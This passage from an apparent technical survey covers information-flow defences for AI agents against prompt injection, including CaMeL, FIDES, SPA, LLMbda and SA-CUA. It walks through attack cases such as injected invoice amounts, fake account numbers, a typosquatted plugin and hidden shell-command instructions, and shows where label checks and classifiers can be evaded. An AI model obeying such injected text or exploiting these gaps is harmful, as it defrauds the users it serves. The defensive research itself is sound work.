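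In a test closer to the office assistant, the researchers replayed tool calls from an agent under attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. With a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and had a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. A policy that blocked every call that had side effects and an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, and the benchmark's attacks targeted the agent, not Sightline's classifier.

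Misses were more common when the model was very confident in its output. In a separate analysis with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10.1% of real influences in the most confident fifth of cases. A decision to approve a payment may well be short and confident, so the average miss rate could understate the risk for the decisions that matter most. Setting a separate cut-off for each level of confidence corrected the higher miss rate in the researchers' data.

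Sightline's running time is unlikely to be an obstacle. It takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per recorded call, or about 2% more time if it records attention while the model writes. If a closed model's attention isn't available, an open model can read the same prompt and output instead. This was about as accurate in tests where the researchers treated open models as closed.

### What a missed influence does to the guarantee

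The earlier proof that every exposed process has the label U depends on taking the full join at every read. If a system drops a label because the input seemed to have no influence, an exposed process can remain at T. The proof then no longer holds, and a measured error rate replaces it.

Errors can also accumulate. Suppose a label must survive n model calls in a row, each of which loses it independently with probability ε. It reaches the end with probability

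(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1% and 20 calls, the label survives in about 82% of chains and disappears in the other 18%. The influence weights in MemLineage, the signed memory design, failed in a similar way when the agent summarised its own summaries. A method that is accurate for one call may therefore be unsafe for a long task.

An average also holds only if the attacker isn't choosing the cases. Someone who finds a style of email that the classifier misses can send it every time, and the calibration then no longer describes what the assistant receives. A missed label removes the kernel's protection, though the email must still steer the model for the attack to succeed.

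These methods also have to interpret content. If the kernel relies on them to allow payments, the classifier or judging model becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though an attacker can influence what it reads. It is safer to keep two labels. The kernel uses the full join to decide whether a payment may go ahead, and the estimated label helps with choices where a mistake would do little harm, such as which warnings an employee should read first. The estimates then help with investigation but don't recover any of the refused payments.

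### Prismata: labels on parts of a web page

A system can also label the data it reads more finely, without estimating what the model did with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the website it came from. That is still too coarse for an online shop, where a product page may contain both the seller's description and strangers' reviews. *Prismata* (2026) gives each element of a page its own trust label and a capability that limits what the agent may do with it.

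The labelling itself has to resist injection, or a review could declare itself trustworthy. A browser represents a page as a tree, in which a section might contain a list and the list might contain reviews. When Prismata decides what the agent may do with an element e, one of its checks uses only path(e), the branch leading to that element. If an injection i lies elsewhere on the page, then

path(e) with i present = path(e) with i absent,

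so the injection can't affect that decision. This is noninterference applied to a label.

Prismata also protects labels from injections further down the same branch. Suppose a cue at depth j, such as the container for customer reviews, shows where outsiders' content begins. Prismata sets the labels from depth 1 to depth j before it reaches any text below the cue, so an injected review can't change them. This argument doesn't cover attacker-controlled text before the cue. Even without an attack, the labels could be wrong, since the labelling step could mistake a review section for the seller's own text.

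Once the labels exist, deterministic code checks every action before it reaches the browser. The code might let the agent press the shop's order button but not follow a link in a review. But if the text of the review enters the model's context, it can still influence whether the agent presses the button. Under the contamination rule, that click has the label U even though the button is trusted.

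## Splitting the work so that the acting process stays trusted

Finer labels don't help once an outsider's text is in the context of the model that acts. An agent avoids this problem by splitting the work between two processes so that the one that acts never reads the text. The planner may take consequential actions and reads only trusted data, while a *quarantined process* reads the untrusted data and may not take such actions. In the office assistant, the mail reader is the quarantined process.

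An ordinary message from the mail reader would contaminate the planner, so the kernel stores the mail reader's result and gives the planner a *reference* to it, a name such as x. The planner can put x into a tool call but can't read the stored result. When the planner makes the call, the kernel replaces x with the stored value and checks that value's label.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the accounts department how much this morning's invoice is for, and then to pay it.

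| Event | Planner | Mail reader | Value stored under x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the request and the supplier register | T | T | None |
| Planner asks for the amount due and receives the name x | T | T | None |
| Mail reader opens the email and stores the amount | T | U | €400, label U |
| Planner sends x to the accounts department: **allowed**, since the policy accepts untrusted text in internal messages | T | U | €400, label U |
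| Planner asks to pay x to the account in the register: **refused**, since the amount is U | T | U | €400, label U |

The planner stays at T, so it can still pay a fixed monthly fee from the register after the mail reader has opened the email. But it can't pay this invoice, because an outsider supplied the amount. Splitting the work protects the planner's choice of action but doesn't make the data used in that action more trustworthy.

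The reference must not convey any information about the email. In the table, the kernel issues the name x before the mail reader opens anything, so an attacker can't use the name or its timing to signal to the planner.

### From the dual-model pattern to CaMeL

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed this split for language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from an email without obeying an email that told it to delete everything. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, summarise the pattern as a privileged model that has the tools but never sees untrusted data and a quarantined model that sees the data but has no tools, with the two exchanging only references.

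A year later, *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) combined a similar split with the labels T and U. In its system, f-secure, the planner writes one step at a time. Each step names a tool or model and its inputs, and can refer to an earlier result by number. Before the planner writes the next step, a security monitor shows it the trusted results and leaves the others as references. The monitor checks each item separately, so if a search returns two emails from trusted colleagues and one from an outsider, the planner can read the colleagues' emails. This is safe only if the system can verify who sent each email.

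Wu and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for the plan. Let π be a sequence of steps and q the user's request, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of the available information that differ only in their untrusted parts. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

An outsider therefore can't make any plan more or less likely. The theorem covers the steps but not the values behind the references, so a false account number could still reach the payment tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that f-secure doesn't check the integrity of the arguments at every tool call. The proof also excludes attacks that stop a tool or model from working. The planner writes a new step whenever one fails, so an outsider who can cause a failure can affect the plan.

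CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds the missing check on arguments. Willison wrote that it builds on his pattern and addresses a flaw in it. The privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the untrusted data. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email   = find_email("this morning's invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the amount due?", email)
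account = supplier_register("Supplier A")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny". A hidden instruction in the email can't add a fifth line to the program. It can change the value of `amount`, but the policy for `pay` can refuse any amount that came from an email.

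### FIDES step by step

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, receives the result and then chooses the next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. Every message in the conversation has a label. The user's request normally starts at T. A tool result can have one label for the whole result or a separate label for each field, such as the subject and body of an email. The conversation's label, H, is the join of the labels of everything in it, and anything the model writes next also gets the label H.
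2. When a tool returns a value v, FIDES compares L(v) with H. If L(v) ⊑ H, the value enters the conversation. If not, FIDES stores the value in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so H stays the same. Once a conversation is at U, hiding untrusted values would protect nothing, so FIDES shows them.
3. The model can pass a variable to a tool without opening it. It can also have a quarantined model, which has no tools, answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of H and the labels of the variables used. If the main model needs to read a variable itself, it can *inspect* it, but the variable's label then joins H.
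4. Before a tool runs, FIDES replaces the variable names with their values and checks the policy.

For a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the strict policy for a consequential action is

L(f) ⊔ L(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(aₙ) = T,

where L(f) is the label of the conversation in which the model chose the tool. A company can use a looser policy for messages, which requires a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. The assistant can then send the accounts department a summary of an outside email. The email can still spoil the summary, for example by instructing the quarantined model to return an empty one, but it can't change the recipient.

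A little information from untrusted data may reach the planner even when FIDES hides every untrusted field. In the researchers' tests, each hidden field of each email became a separate variable, so the model could still count the emails, and outsiders can change that number.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES had become an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework replaces every untrusted tool result with a reference and sends any question about the result to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and answers only once, and its output stays untrusted. Developers can turn off this hiding and rely on the policy check alone. The main model may then follow a hidden instruction, but the framework still refuses a tool call that breaks the policy, or asks a person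 to approve it.

Microsoft is considering letting labels decay when the framework shortens a long conversation. This would allow some work that the labels would otherwise block, but it would break the rule that a summary keeps the labels of everything it replaces.

### LIO and the toLabeled operation

Programming-language researchers built the same structure before anyone applied it to agents. LIO, a Haskell library, gives each computation a *current label* that changes as it would under the low-water mark policy.

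LIO's toLabeled operation runs part of a program separately. That part can read untrusted data and drop to U, and its result comes back in a sealed container with a label. The rest of the program can pass the container on, and stays at T unless it opens the container. In the invoice example, the planner would run the mail reader inside toLabeled and receive the amount as a sealed value.

Zhou and colleagues used LIO in ELBA, a system in which agents act by writing Haskell programs. A type checker examines each program before it runs, and a program can start another agent. Putting that agent inside toLabeled reproduces Willison's dual-model pattern and improves on it, because the agent keeps its tools while Willison's quarantined model has none. LIO checks the agent's current label each time it uses a tool, so the mail reader could search the company's archive for an earlier invoice after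 opening the email, but it couldn't make a payment.

### When the next step depends on the email

A planner can work with references only if it doesn't need the hidden value to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the available data are d. The task is *data independent* if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d,

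which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. Forwarding an email is data independent, and so is sending a summary of it if a quarantined model writes the summary. "Create a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting" is data *dependent*, because the right actions differ from one inbox to another. In FIDES, the planner has to inspect something to find out whether there is a request. It then drops to U, and the strict policy refuses the calendar event. The researchers suggest revealing only a yes or no and letting the policy accept it, which is a form of promotion.

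A program written in advance can branch on a hidden value without the planner reading it:

```
if amount > 1000:
    pay(account, monthly_fee)
```

Both arguments of `pay` come from the supplier register, so both are T, but the sender of the invoice still decides whether the payment happens. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*. The confidentiality guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES does not cover implicit flows. It covers data that a tool call moves directly, but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. They argue that a full noninterference guarantee would forbid too much useful work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported a leak through an implicit flow in their own system.

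Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, closes this gap by labelling the control context, meaning the decisions that led the program to its current step. They call it the program-counter label. Write C for this label, which starts with the label of the user's request. A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ gets

L(step) = C ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ).

Inside a branch that depends on a condition g, SPA replaces C with

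C′ = C ⊔ L(g).

(Girrens and Wang place more trusted labels higher, so the integrity part of their formula is a meet.) In the program above, the condition depends on `amount`, so L(g) is U and C′ is also U. The payment inside the branch is therefore U even though its arguments are T, and SPA rejects the plan. An "else" branch would get the same C′, because SPA checks the plan before it runs, when either branch could still be taken. After the branches end, C returns to its earlier value, because the later steps run whichever branch was taken. A loop's body gets the label of the list it works through, because whoever controls the list controls how many times the loop runs.

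SPA can check a whole plan in advance because its planning language is very small. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something to the user, branch or loop. If the check fails, the user gets an error and the planner can't revise the plan, so it can't keep trying until a plan passes. An outsider still has a little influence, because SPA abandons a plan when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. A malformed email could prevent a payment later in the same plan, but couldn't cause one.

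The design also covers work that spans several days. Suppose the user asks the assistant on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores Monday's result with its label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the result, written by an earlier planner from trusted inputs. It adds a retrieval step to the new plan, and the stored result comes back with its original label.

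SPA also has an optional mode that keeps tool descriptions from outside companies away from the planner. A model invents the tools that the request seems to need, the planner uses them, and a later stage matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about 75% of trials, so the mode is not yet practical.

### Test results against attacks

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With their label checks on, CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all stopped every attack that counted under their policies.

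The FIDES results help separate the effect of label checks from the effect of splitting the work. Costa and colleagues ran the tests with GPT-4o in 2025 and reviewed the successful attacks by hand. Without checks, they confirmed 152 successes against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 were possible because the FIDES model could still inspect the hidden text and obey it. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. None succeeded against a version of FIDES that could never inspect a variable, even without checks. So an ordinary agent with label checks is as secure as FIDES on this benchmark, and the reason to split the work is to complete more tasks.

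Two choices in that test favoured the defence. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. They also say that the policies they used don't check tool arguments. Under such a policy, an agent could send a payment to a false account number from an invoice if the planner had chosen to pay while at T.

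SPA's result comes from 949 attack runs in 2026 with the small model gpt-5.4-nano. Four attacks, all in one banking task, succeeded when the label checks were off, and none succeeded when they were on. Fixing the plan in advance therefore provided most of the protection on this benchmark, and the checks stopped the remaining attacks.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer a good test of defences that use current models. Zhou and colleagues reran CaMeL and ran ELBA on the benchmark's Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the policies switched off. The researchers then tested ELBA as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. Whenever a subagent received an injected instruction, they deleted its real task and left only the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks achieved their goal without policies,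 depending on the model, but none of the 735 attempts on each model did with policies on. This is better evidence for the label checks than the standard attacks provide, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

An attacker who studies a particular defence could still find a gap in its policies, its labels or the channels it monitors. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly tested such defences on fixed sets of attacks, and that earlier defences based on training or filtering had also looked strong on such sets until attackers adapted. In their own small adaptive test of one defence that enforces rules on tool calls, the defence held. But they used a single weak model and one style of attack, and they didn't test CaMeL, FIDES or SPA, so the question remains open.

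### How much work the split recovers

The cost in lost work varies widely between tests:

| System | Model and tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (2025) | o3, AgentDojo | 84% (undefended agent) | 77% |
| CaMeL (2026 rerun) | Four newer models, Slack tasks | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| ELBA (2026) | The same four models, Slack tasks | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |
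| FIDES (2025) | GPT-4o, average of four AgentDojo suites | 61% | 50% |
| SPA (2026) | gpt-5.4-nano, AgentDojo | 53% | 29% |

The first row comes from Narisetty and colleagues' account of CaMeL's original results. The rows differ in models, tasks and policies, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

FIDES is most fairly compared with an ordinary agent under the same label checks, which completed 42% of tasks on average. Splitting the work raised average completion by about 8 percentage points. The gain was largest on the Slack tasks, where completion rose from 20% to 48%. On the travel tasks it fell from 73% to 41%, because the policy already allowed many of the travel tools in untrusted conversations. Hiding data in variables therefore helped little, and GPT-4o could confuse the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over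 the ordinary agent grew to 16 points.

Hiding data reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, even when no policy refuses anything. With the checks off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction puts the drop at only 6.3%. CaMeL also takes more computation. Narisetty and colleagues report that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it was much slower than defences that only filter or rephrase text, because CaMeL has to write a program, interpret it, rewrite it after errors and call a second model to read untrusted data.

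*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. The o1 results support this for tasks that fail because the model handles references badly. But better planning can't help a model complete a task that the policy forbids. In the Slack rerun, recent models completed most tasks under CaMeL's split design without policies, but fewer than a third with them. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An assistant that mostly forwards and summarises documents should therefore lose far fewer tasks than one that has to act on what they contain.

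### When the action needs a value from the email

According to SPA's failure log, about 53% of trials with label checks on stopped before any tool ran, typically because the plan would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted arguments. Many of these trials were legitimate tasks. FIDES failed banking tasks for a related reason, since those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a transaction.

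Paying this morning's invoice has the same difficulty, because the amount is still U. The kernel must refuse the payment unless something authorised to promote the amount does so. The company could instead change the policy to let `pay` accept untrusted amounts, but that would have the same effect as promoting every amount without checking it.

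## Sanitisers and how they promote data

The company gives one process, the sanitiser, the privilege to promote data (in Flume, the capability v⁺) so that the payment for this morning's invoice can go through. Whether the payment is safe then depends on what the sanitiser does between receiving the email and sending out an amount.

### One promotion, step by step

Suppose the invoice contains the line "Amount due: €400.00".

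1. The mail reader, at U, sends the email to the sanitiser. The kernel allows this because the sanitiser holds the privilege.
2. The sanitiser searches for a line that consists of "Amount due: €", some digits, a point and two more digits. It rejects the email unless it finds exactly one.
3. It converts the digits into a whole number of cents, 40,000, and discards the email.
4. It sends the number to the planner as T. The kernel checks that the sanitiser holds the privilege and delivers the message without examining it.
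5. The planner, still at T, pays 40,000 cents to the account in the supplier register.

The sanitiser builds a new value in step 3 because two programs can read the same text differently. "€1.000" means a thousand euros in Germany and one euro in Ireland. If the sanitiser forwarded the text, it might approve one euro and the payment tool might send a thousand. It therefore passes on the amount as a number of cents, which has only one reading.

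The sanitiser should also start afresh for each email. Otherwise, an email that exploits a bug in the sanitiser could change how it handles the next one.

The kernel doesn't examine the message in step 4, so the trusted computing base includes the sanitiser, its parsing library and any list it consults. Unlike a bug in the mail reader, a bug in the sanitiser can cause a payment, which is a good reason to keep the sanitiser short.

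### Clark and Wilson's rule for untrusted input

Businesses had to turn outside data into reliable records long before they had AI agents. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that integrity is the main security concern in business data processing, whereas most discussions of computer security focused on disclosure. In their model, the records that a company must protect, such as the supplier register, are *constrained data items*. Anything that arrives from outside, such as an email, is an *unconstrained data item*.

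Only certified programs, which they call transformation procedures, may change constrained items. If a procedure accepts unconstrained input, its certifier must establish that it handles every possible input safely, by either producing a valid constrained item or rejecting the input. For a procedure *s* and a set *V* of valid items, the requirement is

s(u) ∈ V ∪ {reject} for every input u.

Testing *s* on a thousand invoices doesn't establish this, because an attacker can write an invoice unlike any of them. A programmer can check the short parser in step 2 by reading its code, but nobody can check a language model that way. If a sanitiser uses a model to find the amount, an ordinary program has to check the model's answer, so that the requirement holds whatever the model returns.

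The company also has to define *V*. If every positive amount is valid, a fraudulent demand for €4,000 passes. If valid amounts are limited to those on open purchase orders, the demand passes only when the company has an open order for that amount.

The model also requires the system to keep a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, so a procedure certified to record amounts can't change account numbers. Only the certifier may change the list, and the certifier may not run the procedure. In the office assistant, this separation of duties would stop the planner from writing or modifying its own sanitiser. Each procedure must also log enough to reconstruct what it did, which would help an investigator find the email that led to a wrong payment.

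Formally verifying a large program for every input is rarely practical. In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) proposed CW-Lite, a weaker model that doesn't require this verification. Programmers declare the interfaces at which a trusted program filters its input, and the program may receive low-integrity data only through those interfaces. A largely automated system then checks the flows between processes for other paths by which such data could reach the program, which administrators can easily create by accident. In one example, an untrusted user's process can change the settings of sshd, the program that handles remote logins, through a scheduled script.

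In the assistant's case, such a check could show that the mail reader can write to a folder from which the sanitiser loads its settings. It wouldn't show a mistake in the sanitiser's parser, because CW-Lite only checks where untrusted data enters. The programmer is responsible for the quality of the filter.

### What the attacker can still choose

Even a correct sanitiser lets an outsider influence trusted data, since that is its purpose. One way to measure this influence is to list every value that the outsider could get promoted. For a sanitiser *s* and fixed trusted data *t*, that set is

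R = { s(u, t) : u is any email }, leaving out rejections.

If R has n members, the outsider can pass at most log₂ n bits through one promotion. The table applies this limit to four kinds of sanitiser, assuming 18-digit account numbers and a register of 200 suppliers.

| Sanitiser | Example | What the sender can choose | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing to a strict grammar | Accept one amount from €0.01 to €9,999.99 in a fixed format | Any of 999,999 amounts | 20 |
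| Extraction of a typed value by a quarantined model | Ask for the account number and accept any 18 digits | Any account number | 60 |
| Selection from a trusted list | Ask which supplier in the register sent the invoice | Any of the 200 suppliers | 7.6 |
| Matching against trusted data | Accept the amount only if it equals the one on the purchase order | Only whether the match succeeds | 0 |

A strict grammar keeps out instructions if its pattern leaves no room for a sentence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) uses 24 such patterns to decide which small items on a screen, such as prices, dates and file sizes, an agent may safely read. The patterns allow letters only in fixed keywords and reject foreign characters that look like ordinary ones. The method also withholds an item if its neighbours in the same row or column would become visible too,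 because an attacker could spread a sentence over several harmless-looking cells.

Real invoices come in too many layouts for one grammar, so a company will probably want a quarantined model to find the amount. Ordinary code can then check that the answer has the right type. The size of R depends only on that check, so a typed amount gives the attacker no more choices than a parsed one. But the attacker has more ways to pick one, because a hidden instruction could make the model return an amount that appears nowhere on the visible invoice. The model could also misread a legitimate invoice.

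A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but that is enough to approve a payment, so the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do. Seip and colleagues make the same objection to systems that let an answer through because it is short: one bit can make the planner take the branch the attacker wants.

### Copying an account number or looking it up

The choice of sanitiser matters a great deal for the account number. If the sanitiser copies the number from the email after checking its length and check digits, a fraudster's number will pass, because check digits catch typing errors and the fraudster's account is real. The planner then pays the fraudster without breaking any of the label rules.

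The sanitiser could instead compare the number in the email with the supplier's number in the register and reject the invoice if they differ. This check blocks the fraudster's number, but any number that passes is already in the register, so it gives the planner no new information.

A simpler design has the planner read the account number from the register instead of the email. That number is T from the start, so it needs no promotion. Comparing the two numbers is still useful as a warning, since a mismatch means either that someone has tampered with the invoice or that the supplier has changed banks. An employee can find out which by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already has.

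A lookup is only as trustworthy as its key. If the user asks to pay Supplier A, the key is T. If the user asks only to pay this morning's invoice, the supplier's name comes from the email, and the result has the label

L(key) ⊔ L(register) = U ⊔ T = U.

The sanitiser then has to promote the supplier's name by selecting it from the register. The sender could still make the company pay the wrong one of its 200 suppliers, but couldn't make it pay anyone who isn't on the register.

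### Robust endorsement

Matching has a property called *robust endorsement*, which means an attacker can make a promotion fail but can't choose what it promotes. The idea comes from research on programs that deliberately release some secret information. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers required that an attacker be unable to influence what such programs release.

Seip and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for agents. A component that never sees the candidate value *v* first works out what the value should be from trusted data *t*. Call the acceptable values g(t). A deterministic program then promotes *v* only if

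v ∈ g(t).

The email has no influence on g(t), so every value in R also belongs to g(t).

Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. In a robust check, a model that hasn't seen the post names the package from its own knowledge, and ordinary code compares the two names. Asking another language model whether "termcolor" is the right package isn't robust, because that model has to read the name, and an attacker can publish a package whose name is itself a persuasive sentence.

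The protection depends on how many values g(t) contains. If it contains one, the attacker can only cause a rejection. Seip and colleagues also allow a short list or a pattern. If the task leaves a program's version open and the pattern accepts any version number, an attacker could choose an old version with a known flaw, even though no outsider influenced the pattern.

### Non-malleable promotion

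Robust endorsement doesn't cover an attacker who uses a secret without knowing what it is. Suppose the quarantined model can read both the invoice and the company's confidential budget. A dishonest supplier writes that the amount due is "whatever remains in this month's budget". The model fills in €7,350, the exact amount remaining, and the sanitiser promotes it as the supplier's claim, even though the supplier never learned the budget.

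Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden addressed this kind of attack in 2017 with a condition called *transparent endorsement*. According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the condition stops attackers from endorsing data that they can't read. The €7,350 depends on the budget, which the supplier isn't allowed to read, so a system with this condition would not promote that figure.

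Cecchetti, Myers and Arden combined transparent endorsement with the robust release of secrets and called the result *non-malleable* information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is non-malleable if an attacker can't turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

To enforce transparent endorsement, the kernel needs confidentiality labels as well as trust labels, because it must determine who may read everything that went into the amount. The company can also avoid this particular attack by giving the quarantined model only the invoice.

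### Promotion under untrusted control

An attacker may also influence *whether* a program promotes something. Garby and colleagues handle this in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. Like SPA, the LLMbda interpreter keeps a program-counter label C for the decisions that led to the current step. The operation endorse takes a value and a target label ℓ. For trust labels, the rule is

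L(result) = C ⊔ ℓ.

With the target T, the result is T if C is T, and U if C is U. A promotion reached through untrusted control therefore has no effect. For example, a program might contain these lines:

```
if email_says_urgent:
    amount = endorse(T, amount)
```

The sender of the email decides whether the second line runs, so C is U there and the amount stays at U. This check is stricter than Flume's, which depends only on whether the process holds the privilege. It also covers programs that a language model writes. If the model has read an attacker's email, its program runs with C at U, so any endorse operations the attacker inserted have no effect.

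The rule also disables the most natural way to write a sanitiser. "If the amount is valid, promote it" tests an untrusted amount, so C is already U when the program reaches the promotion. Garby and colleagues solve this by promoting a copy first and testing the copy:

```
copy = endorse(T, value)
if copy in permitted_values:
    return copy
else:
    return value
```

The test now reads trusted data, so C stays at T. If the value isn't on the list, the function returns the original, which is still U. But until the test finishes, the function holds an unchecked value labelled T. The developer must therefore keep the plain endorse operation out of model-written code and give the model only this function. The list must also be fixed in advance, since an attacker who could extend it could promote any value.

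A chain of promotions can still get around the rule. Suppose a weak sanitiser promotes a free-text summary of an email, and the planner then writes a program based on the summary. The program runs with C at T, so its own promotions succeed, and the attacker gets several promotions from one bad one. Garby and colleagues propose a second version of endorse that marks every value it promotes. The mark spreads to anything derived from the value, and the program stops if it tries to promote marked data. A company could also use the mark in its policies, for example by accepting promoted amounts for payments but not for changes to the supplier register.

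They haven't proved exactly what the mark guarantees, and they explain why even defining robustness is difficult. For example, one program promotes a value and uses it to decide whether to promote another. A second program makes the same decision with untrusted data and promotes only the final result. Both return the same value with the same label, so a definition based on final results can't distinguish them, even though the attacker controls whether a promotion happens in the first program but not in the second.

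They have a machine-checked proof that no choice of untrusted inputs and no use of endorse can make a secret affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. They offer no such theorem for integrity once a program uses endorse, because endorse exists to weaken integrity.

They also tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. Promotion raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Their confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points or more in each direction, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

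Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, but this is weak evidence that its promotions are safe, because CaMeL with its policy checks switched off also resisted nearly all the attacks it faced. Randori's plans promote account numbers and amounts straight from a file, without a list or a match. Garby and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the user asked to pay the bill in that file. The account number is still copied from the file, so someone who can edit the file can change where the money goes.

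### Promotion on a computer screen

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, published in October 2026, applies robust endorsement to agents that control a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. A screenshot can mix an application's own buttons with text and buttons from strangers. The system, SA-CUA, therefore blacks out the whole screen by default and uncovers only the parts that its rules attribute to the application, the website's operator or the user.

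The planner sees only the uncovered parts and can't click on the rest. A quarantined model sees everything and answers the planner's questions with typed values, such as a date or a web address, which the planner receives as references. Before the planner can read such a value or use it in a consequential action, it has to promote the value by one of several routes:

| Route | SA-CUA promotes the value if |
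|---|---|
| Task | The user's instruction contains it |
| Recall | A model that hasn't seen it gives the same answer from its own knowledge |
| Expected values | It is on a short list that the planner wrote from trusted data |
| Shape | It has the right form, such as that of a version number |
| Registry | A package index that only trusted maintainers can change contains it |
| Listing | An official list on an approved website contains it |
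| Cross-check | A model that hasn't seen it finds the same answer on an approved website |
| Procedure | It is a shell command, and each of its parts passes a check of its own |

The registry route accepts names from the Ubuntu and Debian archives but not from PyPI or npm, where an attacker could register a name and then recommend it. The cross-check must take its question and search terms from trusted data, because otherwise an attacker could choose the evidence.

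A task involving a backdoored plugin shows how the routes work together. The user asks the agent to install a plugin for the text editor Vim from a link in a Reddit thread. The link gives the owner's name as "tpepe", but the real owner is "tpope". Recall gives a different name from the one in the thread, so the promotion fails. The planner then confirms the recalled name on GitHub and installs the genuine plugin.

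Commands need more care because no pattern of permitted characters separates a safe command from a dangerous one. SA-CUA splits a command into its parts and compares what each program does with what the planner declared the task required. In one test, a comment tells the agent to stop the computer's printing service before downloading some code. The planner declared that the task required downloading and writing files, so SA-CUA refuses the part that stops the service. SA-CUA rebuilds approved commands from their parts and never runs the text from the page.

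A request such as "Follow the instructions on screen" leaves nothing to check against, because it lets whoever wrote the on-screen text define the whole task. SA-CUA returns such requests to the user to be made more specific. The user has to describe each value in the new request but doesn't have to know it.

### How well the routes worked

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. No attack succeeded against either protected system. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

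| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded without protection | Completed without protection | Completed by CaMeL-CUA | Completed by SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks that don't require reading the injection | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 tasks with the injection mixed into useful instructions | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks in which the attack replaces a value the agent needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
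| 36 desktop tasks without an attack | None tried | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 website tasks without an attack | None tried | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA clearly completes more work than CaMeL-CUA, but most of its security seems to come from hiding the screen. In a version without promotion checks, where typed values reached the planner directly and the planner could click anywhere, attacks still succeeded on only 1.5% of the tasks with mixed instructions and 3.8% of those with replaced values. The checks prevented only a few attacks in this test, and the attacks were not designed to defeat the routes.

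The completion rates may also be optimistic, because Seip and colleagues developed the routes using these kinds of tasks and let GitHub confirm repository names even though anyone can publish there. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or the equivalent of 4.2 times as many after the provider's discount for repeated text.

The email tasks come closest to the office assistant. In some of them, the user asks the agent to collect invoices from named suppliers and forward them to a colleague in accounts. One genuine invoice comes from acme-supplies.com, and a fake one from acme-suppliers.com. A trusted file lists the open invoices and their senders' addresses. SA-CUA uncovers an email in the inbox only if its sender matches an address in the file, so the fake invoice stays hidden.

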